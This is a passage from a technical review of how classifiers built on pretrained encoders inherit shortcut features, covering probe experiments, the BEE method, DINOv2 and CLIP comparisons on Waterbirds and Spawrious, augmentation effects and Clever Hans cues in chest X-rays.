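Average activations predict much less well what a fine-tuned model learns. A ranking of the features by how far they move the average activation had a correlation of 0.63 with their ranking under fine-tuning, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of the mismatch depends on where the experimenters measured the activations, since the correlation was 0.85 at the final position in the prompt, just before the model answers. A single odd word barely changes an average over a whole passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to detect it. The strength of short planted strings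 in fine-tuning fits this explanation, although the experimenters could not confirm the cause.

Fine-tuning also responded to changes that hardly affected the probe. Instructions that named the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, while the probe barely changed even when the instructions preceded the passage. Making the losing feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence of a passage into an obvious lie, changed only one of 663 probe results but reversed 58% of the nearly tied contests under fine-tuning.

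Adding counterexamples helped both methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the training set. Adding one of the two missing combinations was enough to correct the other in 69% of pairs, but this usually failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger. So on Waterbirds too, a few dozen exceptions might be enough to counter a moderate shortcut but far too few to counter a strong one.

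The probe's ranking of features was almost the same on four other language models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. This is mixed evidence for inheritance as defined here. The encoder's geometry largely determines which feature the probe uses, but replacing the encoder with another of these models would rarely change the outcome. These experiments are less reliable than the published image studies. AI tools did much of the work, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the experimenters give the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

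### Reading shortcuts from a classifier's weights

All the tests so far require someone to name the shortcut in advance. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) presents BEE, a method intended to find shortcuts by examining a linear probe's weights. BEE uses encoders such as CLIP that represent images and text in the same space.

BEE starts the weights for each class at the representation of the class's name, so the weights for "fire truck" begin as CLIP's representation of those words. Training on labelled photographs then moves them. If many of the fire trucks appear with firefighters, the weights may drift towards "firemen". To find such concepts, the researchers generate captions for the training photographs, extract key phrases, and remove any phrase that refers to one of the classes. They then score each remaining concept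 c for each class k:

score = w_k·M(c) − min over all classes j of w_j·M(c)

Here w_k is the trained weight vector for the class and M(c) is the encoder's representation of the concept. If "firemen" has a product of 0.30 with the fire-truck weights and 0.05 with those of the least similar class, its score is 0.25. The subtraction removes concepts that resemble every class equally. BEE then sorts the concepts for each class by score and keeps those before the point where the curve of sorted scores lies furthest from a straight line between the highest and lowest score.

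Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to an ImageNet-trained linear classifier on CLIP and tested three of the concepts BEE found. For each concept, they generated 1,000 images of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the concept.

| Animal | Added concept | Correct, animal alone | Correct, with concept | Assigned to the associated class, with concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
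| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

None of the images contained the associated class, and the classifier never chose that class for the animals alone. The shift towards one class, shown in the last column, is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall in accuracy. These three striking examples come from a long list, so they don't show how large the effect typically is. In a test on medical notes, adding the phrase "chest examination" to every note lowered a classifier's recall on abnormal cases by 2.2%.

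The concepts BEE finds can also partly substitute for counterexamples. Păduraru and colleagues removed every bird on the wrong background from the Waterbirds training set and fitted a linear probe to CLIP. The probe's worst-group accuracy was 43.2%. When they penalised weights that favoured one class over the other on BEE's concepts, accuracy rose to 57.9%. The same penalty with randomly chosen concepts gave 46.6%. Group DRO did no better than ordinary training, at 38.9%, since the training set lacked the groups it is meant to protect.

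### Whether these shortcuts come from the encoder or the data

The paper reports that the shortcuts persist under full fine-tuning. Its main evidence comes from networks that other people trained on ImageNet, independently of CLIP. Adding firemen to peafowl images cut accuracy from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet-50, 55.9% for a large vision transformer and 81.5% for another transformer, Swin-B, so the cue also causes errors in networks whose layers were all trained on ImageNet. The paper doesn't test full fine-tuning of CLIP itself, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would strengthen or weaken the shortcut that the linear probe relied on.

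Păduraru and colleagues infer that the shortcuts come more from the downstream dataset, here ImageNet, than from the pretrained encoder, though they say formally separating the two remains an open problem. Independently trained networks make the same kind of mistake, and BEE recovers the known shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA. Both observations suggest that the task data can produce these associations without CLIP, but they don't rule out a contribution from CLIP. Web photographs and captions probably link firefighters to fire engines too, in which case the encoder and the task data would both lead a classifier to the same shortcut.

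Two details are consistent with such a contribution. The classifier on CLIP lost 94.7 points on peafowl with firemen, more than nearly all the independent networks in the comparison. That may reflect CLIP's own associations or a selection effect, since the researchers looked for concepts that misled this classifier. Also, BEE's score uses the final weights without subtracting the starting ones, so "firemen" might score highly for "fire truck" before training, because their meanings are related.

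Yang, Huang and Wei reach the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*. When they blurred a photograph of a bird except for its head and tail, a linear probe, a fine-tuned network and a network trained from scratch all identified the species. When they also revealed a patch showing a bird feeder, the probe and the fine-tuned network got it wrong, while the network trained from scratch still got it right. They attribute the error to ImageNet, where feeders appear with a different bird. This is a single photograph, and a network trained from scratch is only a rough control, but the example illustrates that the same mistake can persist after full fine-tuning. The comparison between separately trained ImageNet networks could not test this.

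Separating the two sources would take two encoders, one pretrained with the link between firefighters and fire engines and one without it. Each encoder would need two linear classifiers, one fitted on ImageNet as it is and the other on a version without firefighters in the fire-truck photographs. If the rate of false "fire truck" answers changed with the target set but hardly at all with the encoder, the explanation that Păduraru and colleagues favour would be right for this shortcut. Fully fine-tuning both encoders on both sets would show whether the result also holds when the encoder can change.

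Pretraining two such encoders takes a lot of compute, but partial tests would take less. Researchers could compute BEE's scores from the starting weights and report only the change during training. They could also show the generated peafowl images to zero-shot CLIP, and refit the linear classifier after removing the photographs of firefighters from ImageNet. Suppose refitting reduced the rate of false "fire truck" answers from 93.4% to 30%. The removed photographs would account for about 63 points, and the other 30 could come from CLIP or from associations elsewhere in ImageNet.

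## Comparing how much reliance different pretrained encoders pass on

Few people who build classifiers can pretrain an encoder, but most can choose among released ones, so it would help them to know which encoders pass on the least reliance on shortcuts. A ranking can guide that choice, but it rarely shows which difference between the encoders explains the result, because they differ in several ways at once.

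### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Every encoder should get the same target photographs, with the same labels and the same exceptions to the shortcut, because the encoders' ranking can change with the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) compared five frozen encoders (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt, CLIP, DINOv2, and MAE) on four datasets, which gave ten pairs of encoders per dataset and 40 in total. In 35 of these pairs, the same encoder stayed more accurate when the researchers changed the balance of the target data. In the other five, the order was not consistent.

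How encoders compare also depends on the amount of target data. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, fitted linear probes to four encoders of the same size. With all of ImageNet's training photographs, the CLIP probe reached 78.7% and the MoCo-v3 probe 76.5%. With one randomly chosen photograph per class, the CLIP probe fell to 31.7%, below the MoCo-v3 probe at 38.8%.

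A comparison of encoders also has to keep the source of the labels the same. Liu, Dong and Lei mainly studied "students", classifiers trained on labels assigned by a weaker model. When the weaker model had learned from biased data, giving the student balanced photographs instead of biased ones reduced the student's advantage over the weaker model in 32 of the 40 pairings. If the labels already carry a shortcut, the balance of the photographs isn't enough to describe the target data.

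Giving every probe the same weight penalty makes the comparison unfair, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the encoder's representations. If two encoders produce identical vectors except that one's are ten times as large, its probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, so a penalty of τ‖w‖² is 100 times smaller for the same τ. Rescaling the representations is fairer, as is searching a wide range of penalties for each encoder with the same number of attempts. Full fine-tuning has the same problem with the learning rate, since a rate that barely changes one encoder may overwrite another's pretrained features.

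A comparison should also use the same rule to select the best run for every encoder. Choosing the penalty by average accuracy on biased validation data favors reliance on the shortcut, while choosing it by worst-group accuracy requires additional group labels. Either rule is defensible, but using different rules for different encoders mixes the effects of the rules with differences between the encoders.

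Input size can also affect comparisons between encoders, and it is easy to overlook. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) fitted probes to DINOv2 encoders on Waterbirds photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging the photographs to 518 by 518 pixels raised the smallest encoder's worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%, close to the 84.0% that the next larger encoder reached at the original size. Enlarging a photograph adds no detail, but it lets the encoder divide the bird into more patches.

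Even careful comparisons of released encoders usually include only one pretraining run of each. Refitting the classifier with new random seeds doesn't measure how much a second pretraining run would differ. Refitting the plain logistic-regression probes of Rammohan and colleagues gives exactly the same result every time, so a standard deviation of zero is not evidence that the ranking would stay the same if the encoders were pretrained again.

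### Why worst-group accuracy is not enough

A classifier can do badly on waterbirds photographed on land because it relies on the background or because its encoder is poor at telling birds apart. Liu, Dong and Lei give a formula that separates these causes in a simple model. They consider linear regression on a frozen encoder that contains all the core features, mixed to some degree with features of the background. As the numbers of examples and core features grow together, the expected error beyond label noise approaches

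σ_y² γ · [p + (η_test − η_train)² · ‖μ‖²/σ²]

Here σ_y² is the label noise, γ is the number of core features divided by the number of labelled examples, and p is one more than the number of background features that the encoder mixes with the core ones. The terms η_test and η_train are the shares of birds on an unusual background in the test and training data. The term ‖μ‖ is the distance between typical and unusual backgrounds in the representation, and σ is the spread within each kind of background.

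The p term of the error is the same for every group. The other term grows as the mix of backgrounds in the test data moves away from the training mix, and it grows faster if the encoder separates the backgrounds widely. Suppose 5% of the training birds are on an unusual background. Encoder A has p = 10 and ‖μ‖²/σ² = 2, while encoder B has p = 3 and ‖μ‖²/σ² = 10. If all the test birds are on unusual backgrounds, the bracket is 10 + 0.9025 × 2 = 11.8 for A and 3 + 0.9025 × 10 = 12.0 for B. If they are all on their usual background, it is 10.0 for A and 3.0 for B.

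Encoders A and B have the same worst-group error, but A is inefficient everywhere, while most of B's error on the unusual birds comes from the background. More labelled photographs would reduce both errors, because γ multiplies the whole bracket. Balancing the training data would help B much more than A.

Researchers comparing encoders should report worst-group accuracy, average accuracy, and how predictions change when inputs are edited. For Waterbirds, they could paste each test bird onto both land and water backgrounds and count how often the predicted bird changes. If the prediction changes for 4% of birds with one encoder and 20% with another, the second classifier relies more on backgrounds, whatever their accuracies. Counting changed predictions is safer than comparing changes in raw scores, because different probes' scores can have very different scales.

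Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure how much a model relies on an object's surroundings in photographs that are hard to edit realistically. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and turns each one into a vector called a token. The researchers remove one token at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for tokens inside it. If removing a token lowers confidence by an average of 0.005 outside the box and 0.02 inside, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object.

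Removing a token avoids covering part of the image with a grey square, which the model might respond to. But removing one patch of a large lake may change little, because the remaining patches still show water. The ratio is therefore better at detecting a small watermark than a shortcut spread over the whole background. It also counts everything inside the box as core, so it would miss a classifier's reliance on face shape to predict hair colour.

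### Larger and smaller encoders of one family

DINOv2 comes in four sizes. Its developers trained only the giant encoder from scratch, then trained the three smaller ones to reproduce its outputs. This makes the four easier to compare than unrelated encoders, although the giant one differs from the others in training as well as size. Rammohan and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear probe to each size for two tasks. One was Waterbirds, and the other was built from MetaShift, a collection of photographs labelled by context. In the MetaShift task, all the cats in the training photographs are indoors and all the dogs are outdoors, and the test photographs reverse this.

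They also repeated the experiment on crops. For all four encoder sizes, they chose where to crop using the smallest encoder's attention map, which shows how much weight its final layer gives each part of the picture. The crops covered about 8% of each Waterbirds photograph and 10% of each cat or dog photograph, so cropping removed most of the background.

| DINOv2 size | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds crops, worst group | Cats and dogs, average | Cats and dogs, worst group | Cat and dog crops, worst group |
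|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (21 million parameters) | 88.7% | 72.7% | 80.4% | 59.8% | 56.0% | 68.3% |
| Base (86 million) | 94.4% | 84.0% | 90.5% | 68.5% | 68.2% | 76.2% |
| Large (300 million) | 96.9% | 89.3% | 93.1% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 75.5% |
| Giant (1.1 billion) | 97.8% | 92.8% | 94.4% | 78.6% | 76.8% | 76.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose with encoder size on Waterbirds, but on cats and dogs it peaked at the large encoder. Average accuracy followed the same pattern on both datasets, which is consistent with the larger encoders simply having better features.

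The crops help separate the two explanations. The giant encoder beat the small one in the worst group by 20.1 points on whole Waterbirds photographs and by 14.0 points on crops, so most of its advantage remained after most of the background was gone. On cats and dogs, cropping reduced the giant encoder's advantage from 20.8 points to 8.3. Nearly all of that change came from a 12.3-point improvement in the small encoder, so the setting had hurt the small encoder's results more than the giant one's.

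The cropping test is imperfect because some background remains, the crop can cut off part of the animal, and the researchers fitted a new probe to the crops instead of testing the old one on them. The large encoder's accuracy on cats and dogs fell by 3.7 points after cropping, which suggests that the crops lost useful detail.

Fitting the last layer to balanced data also narrowed the gap on Waterbirds to 6.0 points, with worst-group accuracy on whole photographs of 90.4% for the small encoder and 96.4% for the giant one. Even the small encoder's representation therefore contains enough information to classify most birds correctly, but a probe fitted to the biased set doesn't use it well. The balanced probes used a different penalty, chosen by worst-group accuracy, so balance may not account for the whole improvement. Waterbirds are also much rarer than landbirds in the biased set, which may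 explain some of the errors that remained after cropping.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which researchers sometimes use to measure reliance, is also an unreliable measure on the cat and dog task. Every test photograph in this task reverses the training correlation, so reliance on the setting lowers both accuracies and can leave only a small gap between them. For the small encoder, the gap was 3.8 points on cats and dogs and 16.0 on Waterbirds, but the smaller gap is not evidence that the classifier ignores the setting.

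### Self-supervised, image-text and supervised encoders

DINOv2 was trained on images alone, while OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on images paired with captions. The large versions of both have about 300 million parameters. Rammohan and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds and on Spawrious, a benchmark in which dog breeds appear in particular locations in training and in different ones in testing. In its one-to-one version, each breed has its own location, and in its many-to-many version, groups of breeds share groups of locations.

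| Test | DINOv2, linear probe | OpenCLIP, linear probe | OpenCLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 96.9% | 87.5% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 89.3% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
| Spawrious one-to-one, average | 80.8% | 71.0% | 89.8% |
| Spawrious many-to-many, average | 81.9% | 50.6% | 92.4% |

With a linear probe, DINOv2 did better than CLIP on every test. Some of its lead probably comes from better general features. When Cazenavette and colleagues fitted probes to smaller versions of both encoders on ordinary ImageNet, which has no deliberate shortcut, DINOv2 led by 4.3 points. Its 20.1-point lead in the worst group of Waterbirds is much larger, but a small difference in feature quality can have a larger effect on the hardest group.

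The zero-shot column complicates the ranking. On many-to-many Spawrious, OpenCLIP classified 92.4% of the test dogs correctly when it only compared each picture with the breed names. A probe fitted to the biased photographs, using the same encoder, classified only 50.6% correctly. The representation contained enough information about breed, but the probe gave too much weight to location. OpenCLIP may represent location more strongly than DINOv2 does, which would make it a riskier encoder for a probe, but the reliance on location appeared only after the probe was trained on biased data. On Waterbirds, the probe beat zero-shot classification, perhaps because the class names are unusual.

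The order matches the finding by Ramos and colleagues that compression traces are easiest to read from some caption-trained encoders. Neither result shows that training on captions causes the difference, because DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were also trained on different images.

Supervised encoders are harder to compare. Darbinyan and colleagues' probe on a supervised ResNet-50 reached 60.2% in the worst group of Waterbirds, below every DINOv2 size, but that network is older and has a different architecture, and they fitted the probe without a regularization penalty. Kang and colleagues held the architecture fixed and found that the training method substantially changed how much vision transformers rely on regions outside the object. They compared supervised and self-supervised models on ImageNet rather than on a new task, so their result describes the original models' reliance, not how much of it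 a new classifier inherits.

Rammohan and colleagues also compared a supervised and a self-supervised transformer with the same architecture and ImageNet pretraining data. On Waterbirds photographs, the supervised model placed 39.4% of its attention inside the bird's bounding box, and the self-supervised one placed 68.9%. This difference does not establish that a classifier on the supervised encoder relies more on backgrounds, because an attention map shows where the representation draws its information from but not how the classifier uses it. Among the DINOv2 encoders, the small one placed 82.0% of its attention on the bird and the giant one 60.8%, yet the giant encoder's probe did far better in the worst group.

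The same caution applies to newer encoders. In DINOv3, the share of attention on the bird fell from 76.7% in the smallest model to 57.7% in the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters. In their classification tests, Rammohan and colleagues used the DINOv3 models to choose the crops and kept DINOv2 as the encoder. Those results show which model finds the object best, but not how a probe on DINOv3's own representation would compare.

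### How augmentation can strengthen a shortcut

Many self-supervised methods alter each picture twice, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the encoder to give both versions similar representations. The encoder learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can weaken the core feature more than the shortcut. A crop may remove the bill that identifies a waterbird but keep much of the water, and a colour change may disguise the plumage but leave the lake recognisable.

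They analyse a simplified model with two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, in which all four combinations are equally common. Let q₀ be the chance that two altered versions of a picture still look like the same bird on the same background. Let q_bird be the chance that only the apparent kind of bird differs, q_back the chance that only the background differs, and q_both the chance that both do. Training then produces features of these sizes:

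background: √(q₀ + q_bird − q_back − q_both)

bird: √(q₀ − q_bird + q_back − q_both)

Suppose the four chances are 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The background feature then has size √0.80 ≈ 0.89 and the bird feature has size √0.56 ≈ 0.75, so the encoder represents the background more strongly even though bird and background are uncorrelated in the pretraining data. Balancing that data would not help, because the difference in size comes from the alterations.

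Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a max-margin classifier on this representation will rely on the background. This conclusion needs a further assumption, because in the four-point case of Nagarajan and colleagues the max-margin classifier gives no weight to the background, even when it is very strong. A stronger background leads to reliance if exceptions are few and the classifier can memorise them, or if the encoder has too few dimensions to keep the weaker bird feature. Real representations often meet the first condition.

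To check the assumption about alterations, the researchers trained classifiers to tell two groups apart and then tested them on altered pictures. On all four datasets they measured, the classifiers made more errors when the groups shared a background but differed in class than when the groups shared a class but differed in background. The alterations therefore damaged the core feature more than the spurious one, as the mechanism requires.

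The experiments used SimSiam, a self-supervised method, to pretrain each encoder from random weights on the biased benchmark itself, then fitted the linear classifier to a balanced subset. Starting from random weights rules out shortcuts from an earlier ImageNet encoder, and the spurious feature is not correlated with the label in the balanced subset, so errors in the worst group are more likely to come from the representation. Resampling the pretraining data to balance the groups did not consistently improve the representation.

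To change the alterations, the researchers prune some weights in the encoder's last layers, which produces a second version of each representation, and train the encoder to match the two. This improved worst-group accuracy on four datasets without using group labels. It also made altered pictures less likely to connect groups through the spurious feature. These results support the proposed mechanism, although pruning could also help for other reasons.

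The mechanism doesn't imply that self-supervised encoders pass on more reliance than others. DINOv2 also learned by matching altered views of the same picture, and its larger versions did well on Waterbirds. Broad pretraining data may make the bird feature strong enough to survive the alterations, whereas an encoder pretrained only on a few thousand Waterbirds photographs has less to learn from. The effect should also depend on the task, since changing the colours would harm a classifier of plumage far more than a classifier of shapes.

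### Pretrained encoders against training from scratch

Rankings of pretrained encoders don't show whether using one is better than using none. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model fails on new data. The model may extrapolate poorly to unfamiliar inputs, or it may have learned a bias from its training data. The paper proposes as a rule of thumb that pretraining can help with poor extrapolation but not with biases in the target data.

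A linear classifier trained on separable target data approaches the max-margin direction whatever its starting weights, so pretrained weights can't correct a background preference created by those data. The pretrained weights have a lasting effect only along directions absent from the target data, where they can help with unfamiliar inputs or preserve a shortcut, depending on how good they are.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule on shifts of both kinds that they built from ImageNet, and on naturally shifted test images, which they sorted by whether the training data contained similar images. Pretraining improved robustness mainly on test images unlike those in the training data. They also found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without the bias could produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset with it. This fits the results of last-layer retraining,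 which needs few images as long as they are balanced.

The argument is strongest when the features stay fixed and only the starting weights of the classifier differ. But pretraining also changes the features, and therefore which of them the max-margin rule weights most heavily. In the cat and dog task, the training photographs contained no cats outdoors or dogs indoors, so a probe that used only the setting would fit them perfectly and get nearly every test photograph wrong. Yet changing the DINOv2 encoder from small to large raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 79.2% with the same biased training set. Better pretraining can evidently reduce the harm from biased target data, at least for a linear probe, though the best of these probes still misclassified about a fifth of the test photographs. Rammohan and colleagues did not train a network from scratch on this task, so the results compare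 pretrained encoders only with each other.

*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) compares pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. It studies position bias, which is how much knowing where things are in a picture helps a classifier. Photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, so a classifier may come to depend on it being there. Position is useless for classifying satellite images, whose borders can fall anywhere, but essential for a set of house-number photographs in which the task is to read the middle digit.

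A vision transformer adds a vector called a position embedding to each patch to mark its place. The researchers estimated how much these vectors contribute to a prediction (φ_P) and how much the image itself contributes (φ_I), partly by shuffling the position embeddings among the patches. They then computed

position bias = φ_P / (φ_P + φ_I)

A small transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2. After fine-tuning on new datasets, pretrained networks had slightly less position bias than networks trained from scratch on the same data. The researchers suggest that pretrained networks may not adjust easily to a new dataset's position bias.

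Networks trained from scratch learned very little position bias on the satellite images, so if pretraining had simply passed on ImageNet's bias, the fine-tuned networks should have shown more of it there. Across datasets, the fine-tuned networks had slightly less bias, which suggests that pretraining didn't simply pass it on. This evidence is weak, partly because the researchers trained each network only once in this comparison. The measure is also position's share of the total contribution from position and image, so it can fall because the image contributes more. If position contributes 2 and the image 6, the bias is 0.25. If pretraining improves the image features and their contribution rises to 8, the bias falls to 0.20, although the response to position hasn't changed. This explanation is plausible because the pretrained networks were considerably more accurate.

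Waterbirds also has a position bias, because most of the birds are near the centre. Rammohan and colleagues found that a probe on a fixed central crop, using the small DINOv2 encoder, had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 72.7% for whole photographs. On the 58 test photographs with the bird furthest from the centre, the central-crop probe's worst-group accuracy fell to 63.6%, though this figure is rough because some of those groups contain fewer than 20 birds. A method can therefore appear to ignore the background on this benchmark when it has only learned to use the centre of the image.

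### Whether a good encoder is enough

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) were much more optimistic in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. They fitted a linear classifier to frozen representations from large pretrained models and reached up to 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels, about the same as group DRO, which uses those labels. Accuracy was higher with larger models and larger pretraining sets.

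Later results confirm the claim for Waterbirds, where the probe on the giant DINOv2 encoder reached 92.8% without group labels. But size and a large pretraining set were not sufficient even there, since the large OpenCLIP encoder reached only 69.2%.

The claim does not extend to other shortcuts. The probe on the giant DINOv2 encoder had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% on one-to-one Spawrious and 52.4% on the many-to-many version. On cats and dogs it reached 76.8%, below the large encoder's 79.2%, so the larger size did not help. On CelebA, a probe on a small encoder classified 94.2% of all test faces correctly by hair colour but only 31.1% of the 180 blond men. That encoder is too small to be a fair test of the claim, but it reached 72.7% in the worst group of Waterbirds, so doing well against background shortcuts is weak evidence of doing well against gender shortcuts. An encoder that does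 well on birds may also still respond to the hospital where an X-ray was taken.

Waterbirds may be an unusually easy test for large encoders because its shortcut, the background, is separate from the bird, and its bird images resemble the photographs used in ordinary pretraining. In CelebA, gender and hair colour appear on the same person, so cropping around the most-attended region doesn't separate them. When Rammohan and colleagues tried it, accuracy on blond men fell to 23.3% because the attention went mostly to the face and body instead of the hair.

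Even with the giant encoder, fitting the last layer to balanced target data raised worst-group accuracy from 92.8% to 96.4% on Waterbirds, from 77.7% to 89.9% on one-to-one Spawrious, and from 52.4% to 73.9% on many-to-many Spawrious. On cats and dogs, where the training photographs contained no exceptions to the shortcut, and so none to balance, the same procedure gave 74.2%, slightly below the ordinary probe.

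## Shortcuts observed in released encoders and the classifiers built on them

Rankings of released encoders on Waterbirds don't show whether a classifier's reliance on backgrounds comes from the encoder or from the Waterbirds training images, in which bird type correlates with background. Researchers can trace a shortcut to the encoder more convincingly by testing a cue that the classifier has no reason to learn from the target task.

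### Fences, tennis balls and hats

Salman and colleagues took such cues from ImageNet's own classes, looking for visual features that go with one class and are easy to draw over any picture. They added each feature to all the ImageNet pictures and confirmed that an ImageNet model's predictions shifted towards the matching class. They then added the same features to test pictures from other datasets and compared networks transferred from ImageNet with networks trained from scratch.

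| Added feature | Matching ImageNet class | Target datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-link pattern | Chain-link fence | CIFAR-10, birds, flowers, food, scenes |
| Yellow disc | Tennis ball | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, aircraft, birds, scenes |
| Hat | Cowboy hat | CIFAR-10 |

In all 11 combinations, the transferred networks' predictions became highly skewed, while those of the networks trained from scratch did not. On CIFAR-10, the fence and the disc skewed the predictions of both linear probes and fully fine-tuned networks. Salman and colleagues chart the skews without giving summary numbers, so it is hard to judge how much of the effect full fine-tuning removed.

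This is stronger evidence of inheritance than a failure on a benchmark. CIFAR-10 has no class for fences, so training on its labels is unlikely to teach a classifier to respond to them. Some of its horses may well stand behind fences, but the chain-link pattern did not skew the predictions of a network trained from scratch on the same images. The pictures with and without the pattern were also otherwise identical, so other differences in content can't explain the result. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the pictures in the worst group differ from the others in more than their background.

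The networks trained from scratch predicted each class about equally often, so the fence did not pull them towards any class. They may still have failed to recognise the pictures behind it. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so a perfect classifier would assign 1,000 pictures to each class, and random guessing would assign about as many.

A pattern that matches no ImageNet class, such as tartan, would have been a useful extra control. If tartan skewed the transferred networks' predictions just as much, the cause would be an inherited sensitivity to bold patterns in general, not ImageNet's fence photographs.

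### Annotations on chest X-rays

Salman and colleagues had to choose each cue before testing it, but Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used a method that can reveal cues nobody has thought of in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's body language, and researchers use his name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

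The method explains why an encoder gives two pictures similar representations. It measures similarity by multiplying the two representation vectors number by number and adding up the products. It then works backwards through the network to estimate how much each region of a picture contributed to each number. Suppose one number is 4 for the first X-ray, with 3 coming from a printed label and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray, the same number is 3, with 2 from a label and 1 from the lungs. Multiplying these adds 4 × 3 = 12 to the similarity. The match between the labels accounts for 3 × 2 = 6 of that, and the match between the lungs for only 1 × 1 = 1.

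Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and captions. They imitated the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of patients with the disease existed. They combined 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays from a public GitHub collection with 2,597 negative ones that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected before the pandemic. In the resulting training set, 62% of the GitHub scans were positive and none of the NIH scans were.

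A linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's frozen representation reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but calling every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would have scored 82.1% on the same test set. The classifier labeled every NIH test scan correctly. On the GitHub scans alone, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative ones.

The relevance maps showed that the similarity between positive scans came from text-like annotations. Maps for the finished classifier showed that annotations also supported its answers. In negative scans, these were usually in the upper right corner. Most of the negative training examples were NIH scans, and the negative GitHub scans had different marks, so they contained little that supported a negative answer.

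This is good evidence that the classifier relied on annotations, although Kauffmann and colleagues did not erase them to see whether its predictions changed. It is unclear how much of this reliance came from PubMedCLIP, because the study tested no other encoder on these scans. The target data linked source and diagnosis so closely that a classifier built on almost any encoder that preserved the annotations could have used them to predict the diagnosis.

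### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

In tests on everyday photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues compared four encoders, all versions of ResNet-50: CLIP, the self-supervised SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and one trained on ImageNet's labels. They fitted linear classifiers to each encoder for two tasks. One was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and the other 16 kinds of fish.

In CLIP, the similarity between some photographs of garbage trucks came partly from a logo in the lower left corner. The other encoders responded mainly to the truck. In photographs of fish such as coho salmon, which anglers often hold up for the camera, CLIP responded to the angler's face, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the angler's body.

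To test whether these cues affected the classifiers, the researchers added a similar logo to all 400 test photographs of trucks, so that the logo no longer indicated a garbage truck. For fish, they selected test photographs that contained people and reweighted the classes to weaken the link between people and particular fish. The table also gives accuracy on fish photographs without people.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
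|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Adding the logo lowered the CLIP classifier's accuracy by 4.5 points and the others' by less than one. With the logo added, 55.1% of the CLIP classifier's errors were predictions of "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the others. All four classifiers were trained on the same photographs, so each could have learned to associate logos with garbage trucks. Only the one built on CLIP used that association noticeably, so in this case the encoder determined whether a correlation in the target data became a shortcut.

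Kauffmann and colleagues then modified CLIP by removing the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. With five maps removed, accuracy was 85.2% on the original trucks and 85.0% on those with the logo. Removing 20 lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of those maps also carried useful information. This comparison is more informative than the one between CLIP and SimCLR, which differ in data and training method, because it changes only a few features of a single encoder.

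The results for fish are harder to interpret. For every encoder, accuracy was lower than on the original set both for photographs with people and for photographs without them. A classifier that relies on people might do worse on both, because the absence of a person can also be a clue. However, the supervised encoder's classifier, whose relevance maps focused on the fish, lost 4.3 points on photographs without people, more than SimCLR's did. Some of these losses may therefore be due to the sets differing in difficulty. Only the Barlow Twins classifier did clearly worse on photographs with people than on those without.

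The errors are better evidence. On photographs with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins chose one of the six classes that most often include people in more than 70% of their errors, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder. But the supervised encoder was trained with labels for these same fish classes, so it would probably have had better fish features regardless of how the other encoders handled people.

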